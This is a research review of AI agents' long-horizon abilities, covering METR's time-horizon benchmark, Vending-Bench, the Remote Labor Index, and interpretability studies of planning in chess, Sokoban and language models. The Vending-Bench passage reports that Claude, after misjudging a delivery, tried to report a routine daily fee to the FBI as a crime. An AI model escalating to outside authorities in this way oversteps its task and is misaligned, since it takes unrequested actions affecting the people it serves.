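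A likely reason is that developers train models mostly on problems whose answers a program can check within seconds. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Delayed feedback is also a problem while an agent is working, because it cannot fix a bad decision until it has evidence that the decision was bad.

### Objections to the time horizon

The set's most obvious weakness is that it has few of the long tasks needed to test the newest models. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take 8 hours or more. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable. In a March 2026 research note, METR called the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

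Cotra, who works at METR, agrees in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that nobody should take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. But Cotra points out that the model solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. This is good evidence that it could do long tasks, even if its exact horizon is uncertain.

The November update added longer tasks, but they are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

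The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In its March note, METR found that 80% of times from individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

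*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that uncertainty in the human times affects the trend less than the horizons themselves. It carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction lowered them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

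If every human completion time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The trend can change only if the percentage error varies with task length. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

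Critics also object that METR's tasks are mostly about software and are unusually tidy. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that can score the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that this speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. One forecast put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

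These ratios overstate the problem with METR's own measurements. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a different index of AI ability, not a METR measurement. METR's March note implies an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, the best model it had tested by then. Naam is right that real work is messier, though, and METR agrees. METR found earlier that agents did worse on messier tasks, and succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

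The choice of curve also affects the result, sometimes in unexpected ways. In METR's March note, researchers recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve slope more gently. This raises the predicted success rate on long tasks, where there is little data to constrain the curve. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR replies that nearly all these results lie within the confidence intervals it had already published, which are very wide.

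*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for a model by a fixed amount each time its human length doubles. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

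This mostly affects older models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to what METR assumes, and human time predicts difficulty well across the whole set. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the relationship stays the same for tasks longer than 30 hours.

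The estimated horizon of any one recent model could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The rapid growth is much harder to attribute to such errors, because a horizon that went from 1 hour to 12 in a year grew by a factor of 12.

### Running a business and doing freelance work

METR's tasks end when a program accepts or rejects the result. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can keep running a simulated vending machine over a long period. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the earnings. Each of these jobs is easy, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens.

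Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run, it finished with less than it started with. Every model failed in some runs, usually after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order. In one such run, Claude tried to restock the vending machine with goods that had not arrived, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

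These breakdowns look more like the self-conditioning in the adding task, in which one mistake in the record leads to others, than the result of running out of memory, since they did not tend to happen when the model's memory filled up. The agents also failed to correct their mistakes, though checking the inventory could have shown them that the goods were still on their way. The models are old by now, and their profits are little evidence of what current ones would earn. But the test shows why an average is a poor guide to sustained work, since a business owner also cares a great deal about the worst run.

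Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the professionals more than about 11 hours. The score is the share of projects where human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

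The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress on work that METR's tasks hardly cover, and it weakens the objection that agents can carry through long tasks only in software.

The completion rate is still lower than a 27-hour horizon might suggest. If freelance projects were like METR's new tasks, a model with that horizon should complete more than half of them. One difference is that a client looks at the whole result, so an animation with a missing scene is unfinished, whereas a program is finished once it passes its tests. Another is that many projects involve video or three-dimensional models, which an agent may be unable to inspect properly, so it has trouble noticing its own mistakes even when it has planned well.

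### How much of a long horizon is planning?

A task can take a person eight hours for different reasons. They might spend most of that time reading about an unfamiliar programming library, typing thousands of lines of routine code, hunting for a bug, or working out a design that every later part of the program depends on. Only the design work is mainly planning. A model that learned the library in training can skip the reading. METR says agents finish faster than people partly because they look up fewer things and often write the code in one go.

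Reliability alone can greatly affect how long a task an agent can carry through. In the adding task, every model had the same plan, but the longest list they could handle ranged from about six words to more than 2,000.

On METR's tasks, however, random slips do not seem to be the main cause of failure. If they were, a model would often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. So the result depends heavily on whether the model has what the task requires. That may be a piece of knowledge or a workable approach. The results don't show which, because a model that makes the same bad plan every time fails every time, just as a model that lacks the knowledge would.

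Repair probably matters more as tasks get longer. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that nobody could have known about before. An agent could not plan all of this at the start, but it can make a lot of progress by choosing a sensible next step, checking the result and changing course, and it may never need to look far ahead.

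Agents that complete long, well-specified software tasks probably do so mostly through knowledge, reliability and the ability to fix their mistakes, and less through planning. No study has measured how much each contributes, and the contributions may not separate cleanly, since a good plan is little use to an agent that cannot carry it out. Planning should matter more when an early choice limits everything that follows and feedback comes too late to fix mistakes. METR's judgement tasks are closer to this than its coding tasks are, though agents could also do poorly on them because they lack knowledge or taste.

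METR could use the method of Sinha and colleagues to measure more directly how much planning limits agents' horizons. It would give agents an expert's plan for each of its long tasks and see how much their horizons grew. If the horizons hardly changed, planning was not what had limited them.

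## Do game-playing networks look ahead without a search program?

AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching, but *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can play chess very well without a search. Ruoss and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The best network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which they call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this overstates its strength, because online ratings run high and the same network was rated only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. They prefer "master", which is still far above the level of most chess players.

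A rating cannot show how the network does this. It might represent later moves and use them to choose the next one, or it might only recognise a good move from the look of the current board. Stockfish searched before it gave its scores, so all the foresight could be in the training data. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which is happening.

### Two ways to look inside a network

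A *probe* is a small model trained to read particular information from a network's activations. Suppose a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A researcher records these numbers over thousands of games, along with which way the agent later pushed a box off each square, if it did. The researcher then trains a probe, here a simple classifier, to predict the push from the 32 numbers. If the probe predicts well in new games, the activations contain information about the agent's later pushes.

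A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict which way the agent itself would walk. The probe scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. But when they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's move changed to match only 7% of the time. A probe can also work out the answer itself from information about the current board, so researchers compare it with probes trained on an untrained network's activations or on the raw board.

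*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information it stores. Researchers replace an internal activation with one from another run and check whether the output changes. In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. A researcher could change one piece so that the sacrifice no longer works, run the network on both boards, and copy the activations for h4 from the altered run into the original. If the network becomes less likely to play the knight move, it was using information in the h4 activations.

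Patching does not show what that something is. It could be the rook's future move, or just the fact that the rook attacks h4 now.

### What Leela's network computes about later moves

The puzzle comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess program that normally uses a search like AlphaZero's. The researchers removed the search and kept the network, which picks a move in one forward pass. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a given square, such as h4.

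The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself failed, because they could not know which line of play Leela might have represented instead. That left about 22,500 puzzles. In each, the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's follow-up.

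They measured each effect as a drop in the log-odds of the correct first move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

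The network must also carry this information to where it selects the first move. It moves information between squares with *attention heads*, each of which computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

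Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads that matched the piece in this way lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces made little difference. This suggests that the network computes what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

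A probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% was measured only on puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes on an untrained network. The effects also varied greatly with the kind of puzzle. A later move's square mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square that Leela had moved to, and hardly at all in some other sequences. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no clear effect of its own, although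 probes could partly decode them, which is odd because looking ahead in chess requires considering those replies.

Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz found 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half, and patched the third move of one line. This often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as expected if the network represents where both lines lead and compares them.

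Look-ahead does not always determine the move, though. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same filters. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

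Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced them with a quiet, safe move. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved. Caution is usually right in chess, though, and the last layers improve play overall, raising the network's rating from about 1,080 after layer 10 to 2,268 at the end.

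### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban tests foresight more directly, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, with no search procedure and no separate model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can reuse earlier computation. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels with four boxes. On levels with seven boxes, more than it had seen in training, its performance fell by 3.5%.

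They then made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On medium-difficulty levels its success rate rose by about 5%, while a simpler network with memory did not improve. The board does not change during the wait, so an agent with a fixed response to each board would gain nothing from it. The improvement is therefore a behavioural sign of planning, but it is weaker than direct evidence because any process that improves its answer over several passes could benefit, even if it never compares possible futures.

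Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a network of the same design sometimes gains time before pushing a box by walking in a loop, although every step reduces its reward. Most loops begin within the first five steps, and forcing the network to idle for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing a hasty first push. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

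Bush and colleagues used probes to find the route that a similar network represented internally for each box, and drew it as arrows. The arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate as the network ran for longer. In some levels, a path first followed a blocked route and then switched to a longer one.

To test whether these routes affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations on the short route to read "never" and those on the first square of the long route to point in the right direction. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those of edits based on random probes.

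| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The levels were simple and handmade, with 25 of each type plus rotated and mirrored copies. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues got a box to move in the chosen direction 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success, because the network often didn't make pushes that would have trapped the box.

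Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plan. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box is on that square. The plan takes shape in four steps:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target with a direction.
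2. Small groups of weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefer to go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored since the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the path channels also controlled the agent better than editing with probes, because the probes included channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

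It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because they found no value attached to each plan. The fourth step above compares routes, but only crudely. A route's strength does not reflect its length, and short routes tend to win only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

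### Could learned patterns explain the results?

The main rival explanation is that these networks have learned very many patterns and do not look ahead. They do learn patterns. *Chessformer* (2026) found features inside a chess network that respond to pins and to forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. These features are most active on the squares involved.

Learned patterns could explain the high ratings, and more of the chess evidence than they first appear to. "Give up the knight on g6, then mate with the rook on h4" is a standard combination. A network that had learned it as a single pattern could mark h4, and a probe could then read the rook's move from that mark even if the network had never worked out the sequence of moves. The large differences Cruz found between kinds of puzzle also fit this explanation.

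Two of Cruz's results fit the pattern-matching explanation less well. The attention head in layer 12 seems to treat the same arrangement of squares in the same way whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later, which looks more like a reusable step than a memorised combination. The third move of one line also affects the first move of the other, which is hard to explain if the network only matches the current board to a stored answer. Cruz still concludes that the tests cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. But they count strongly against the simplest rival explanation, that the network rates moves by general features of the board without representing later moves.

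The Sokoban network can't be relying on stored patterns for whole levels, because it solves new levels, its plan improves while the board stays the same, and editing a few squares makes it take a different route to the end of the level. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

Those weights are learned patterns too, but each one covers a single step, as a PDDL action does, and in both cases the plan comes from chaining the steps together. This network therefore plans by using learned patterns. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which walls appear or vanish during a level and the internal plan changes to suit. That is close to the test from the first section, which asks whether a choice changes when its later consequences do.

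### How far the findings reach

The chess results come from positions chosen to make look-ahead likely. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The share was 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the kept puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also chose altered boards that changed Leela's preferred move a lot and the weaker network's only a little, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game.

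Skill at puzzles does not reliably indicate playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a later Leela network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle-solving improved more than that of any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points.

In chess, Leela's lookahead seems to reach its limit near the seventh move, and only four of those moves are its own. Lookahead extends much further in Sokoban, where a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. But the playable area of those Sokoban boards is only 8 by 8. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on simple zigzag corridors, it solved all of those up to 15 by 15 but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however long it ran.

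Search programs also do better on hard problems, given enough time. On the hardest Sokoban levels, a deeper version of the network that Guez and colleagues built solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

Nainani and colleagues object that this kind of research uses probes made for a single task to look for moves at fixed distances ahead. Both games suit such probes because the network has separate activations for each square of the board, so a researcher can guess where it would store a future move. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a network playing a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an environment without such a layout.

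## Do language models plan ahead before they write?

Much of the research on latent planning in language models relies on one of two constraints on what can come later in a text. The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first, and a writer has to know the next word before choosing between "a" and "an".

### What counts as latent planning?

Researchers disagree about what would prove that a language model plans ahead. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning if they can decode information about later text from its activations before it writes that text. This definition lets them avoid arguing about whether models plan in the human sense. They admit that a powerful decoder might infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that failing to decode a plan doesn't prove there is none.

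Hanna and Ameisen think this definition is too loose, because it would count the program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 as planning. They set two conditions for latent planning:

1. Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea, and this representation causes the model to write it.
2. Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

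Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second probably does not, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. In "an accountant", by contrast, the later word determines the earlier one. The test for backward planning is close to the one in the first section, which is whether a choice made now depends on what comes later.

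Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, ask whether a model does extra work for the sake of later tokens. It might compute something that doesn't help with the next token but will help later, which they call *pre-caching*. Or the features that help with the next token might also happen to be useful later, which they call *breadcrumbs*. For example, a model writing about a trial represents the legal setting because this helps it predict the next word. A probe could use that representation to predict that "judge" will appear soon, even if the model has done nothing to prepare for it. Wu and colleagues found clear pre-caching in an artificial task. Their results on ordinary text fitted breadcrumbs better, though pre-caching increased with model size.

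Different definitions of planning can lead to opposite conclusions. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and found that a probe could often predict the animal from the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen got similar results with the same model, Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other story's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change.

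The probe had therefore found information that mostly did not determine the animal. The model could still read the rest of the original story, so it may have used that to choose the animal. The words before the animal also did little to prepare for it. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

### How Claude chose a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed.

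To find out what the model represented at the line break, they had to separate its activations into meaningful parts. A single number in a network's activations usually helps to represent many different things. A *transcoder* is an extra network that researchers train to imitate one component of the model, using a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero at any moment. If **h** is the component's input, the transcoder computes

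**z** = *f*(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁), and then output ≈ *W*₂**z** + **b**₂

where *f* is a simple function and training sets the weights *W* and **b**. Each number in **z** is called a *feature*, and ideally each stands for one concept. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

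A *feature circuit* is a map of how features influence one another and the output on a particular input. The mapping method holds the model's attention fixed, so a circuit can show what information moved between two words but not why the model attended to one of them. Researchers test the map by suppressing or strengthening features.

In Claude, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing them changed the line:

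| Change at the line break | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| "Rabbit" suppressed | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| "Green" added | A line ending in "green", which does not rhyme |

The second result meets both conditions. The model chose a different final word and also dropped "like a starving", which would not have led naturally to "habit". However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment.

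### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in the open Qwen-3 models, starting with a much simpler task. Claude 4 Sonnet generated descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote them where necessary, leaving 458. They put a completed example before each one so that the model would continue with an article and a noun. The correct article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately.

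The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and only those with 14 billion or more did so consistently.

To test whether features for the later noun caused models to choose "an", the researchers set those features to zero in cases that a model had got right, which made "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Strengthening random features did not help. None of these changes had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article without planning.

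One objection is that "accountant" and "an" often appear together, so a feature for one might directly promote the other. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the noun's features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features, such as those for writing "an".

The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The larger models correctly wrote "is" before "1". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result when choosing the verb.

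The ability did not carry over to every similar task. When the Qwen models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they chose "la" correctly less than 60% of the time, and few features for the later noun were active. Even the successful cases show planning only one word ahead.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, which require a model to plan further ahead. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the model rhymed more than two tokens sooner.

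At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered versions of that line, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to reach that rhyme from the altered version than from the original.

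Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found both forward and backward planning in all of them, although the smaller models planned less strongly. Instead of training transcoders, they used *steering vectors*:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

The researchers calculated each average from 85 first lines and added the steering vector at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered the model towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

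Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word from second lines that the models had written, then asking the model to complete each line without seeing the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the middle of the line must have contained some clue to the ending.

A difference between the two tests could explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view, so the model could look up the rhyme even if the middle words did little to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes weak preparation easier to detect. However, their test may also measure the effect of the couplet's topic. The meaning of a line about nightfall could easily lead to "light", even if the model had not planned the rhyme when it wrote the middle.

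Where a model stores the information also matters. If it uses "fright" in the first line each time it needs a rhyme, it may not have chosen anything in advance, and changing the activations at "fright" is much like changing the word itself. Information at the line break is more interesting because the model has to put it there.

*Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, compares these two positions in three model families. In many models, probes at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme, and this signal generally grew stronger with model size. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies, so the rhyme signal was not just a general feature of the activations.

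Ma and Rui then patched activations to test whether the models used this information. They copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright", into the original prompt at either the rhyming word or the line break. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced every layer's activations at that position.

| Model | Patched at the rhyming word | Patched at the line break |
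|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. Patching a single layer there redirected at most 63% of its rhymes (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Around layer 30, the main influence on the rhyme shifted from the rhyming word to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of this shift. When the researchers let the new rhyme reach the line break only through those heads, they still redirected 57% of the rhymes.

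The test used only five pairs of prompts, and it counted rhymes without checking whether the middle of the line had changed to suit them. It is therefore good evidence that Gemma-3-27B plans forwards, but it cannot show whether the model also plans backwards. The model may also have stored only the rhyming sound, whereas Claude had features for particular words.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, so two different methods gave the same result for this model. Steering there also worked well in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone cannot explain which models store a rhyme at the line break, since a 9-billion-parameter model did and a 70-billion-parameter one did not.

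### Planning in computer code

Planning is more useful in code, because an early choice can determine whether a program works. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They counted the model as planning if some feature promoted a word that would appear later, and if suppressing that feature removed the later word from the output, changed the next word, and changed at least one word between the two.

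In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the correct code was:

```
subjectmarks.sort(key=lambda x: x[1])
```

A feature for the final "1" was active before the model wrote any of the instructions inside the brackets. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the brackets at once and the program failed its test. In another task, a feature for the number 2 led the model to use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Without that feature, the model tried a simpler method that gave the wrong answer.

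The researchers found planning in 13 of the 60 tasks. In 11 others, the model improvised, meaning that the features promoting a word mattered only just before the model wrote it. The researchers could not classify the other 36. Sometimes the later word was already in the prompt, so the model might only have been copying it. In other cases, suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense, which would remove the later word whether or not the model had planned it.

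The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the formula task, it represented both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model found the right answer, so a model can plan and still fail because it plans for the wrong thing.

All these studies look for a particular word or sound that the model is working towards. These methods could easily miss a plan such as "deal with the simple case first, then the general one", which may not correspond to any single word.

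### How far ahead do activations reach?

Pochinkov and colleagues used two methods to try to recover the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break. In the first, they copied the activations into a run of the same model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. In the second, they trained a simple mapping from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and another program turned that summary into text. The table shows how similar the text from each method was to the real paragraph.

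| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained mapping | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the next five tokens. They contained more information about the subject than about the details. With the trained mapping, 76% of the recovered paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% matched the original in moderate detail. The researchers also tried to recover an outline of the whole answer from the activations at the start, but recovered little beyond its general subject.

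Researchers tracked when information about the next paragraph appeared in Gemma-2-9B, using texts that changed topic between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The model seems to have focused on one paragraph at a time. However, this doesn't show planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a model can represent the next topic without choosing any earlier words to prepare for it.

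How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks of numbered points. They compressed the activations into short codes and measured *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

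*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes and is zero if *A* and *B* are independent. With the grammar, the model's activations before it began to write shared much more information with its first token than with later ones. Ten tokens later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value.

In path-finding, by contrast, when a path had two points between the start and the goal, the model's activations held more information about the second point than the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

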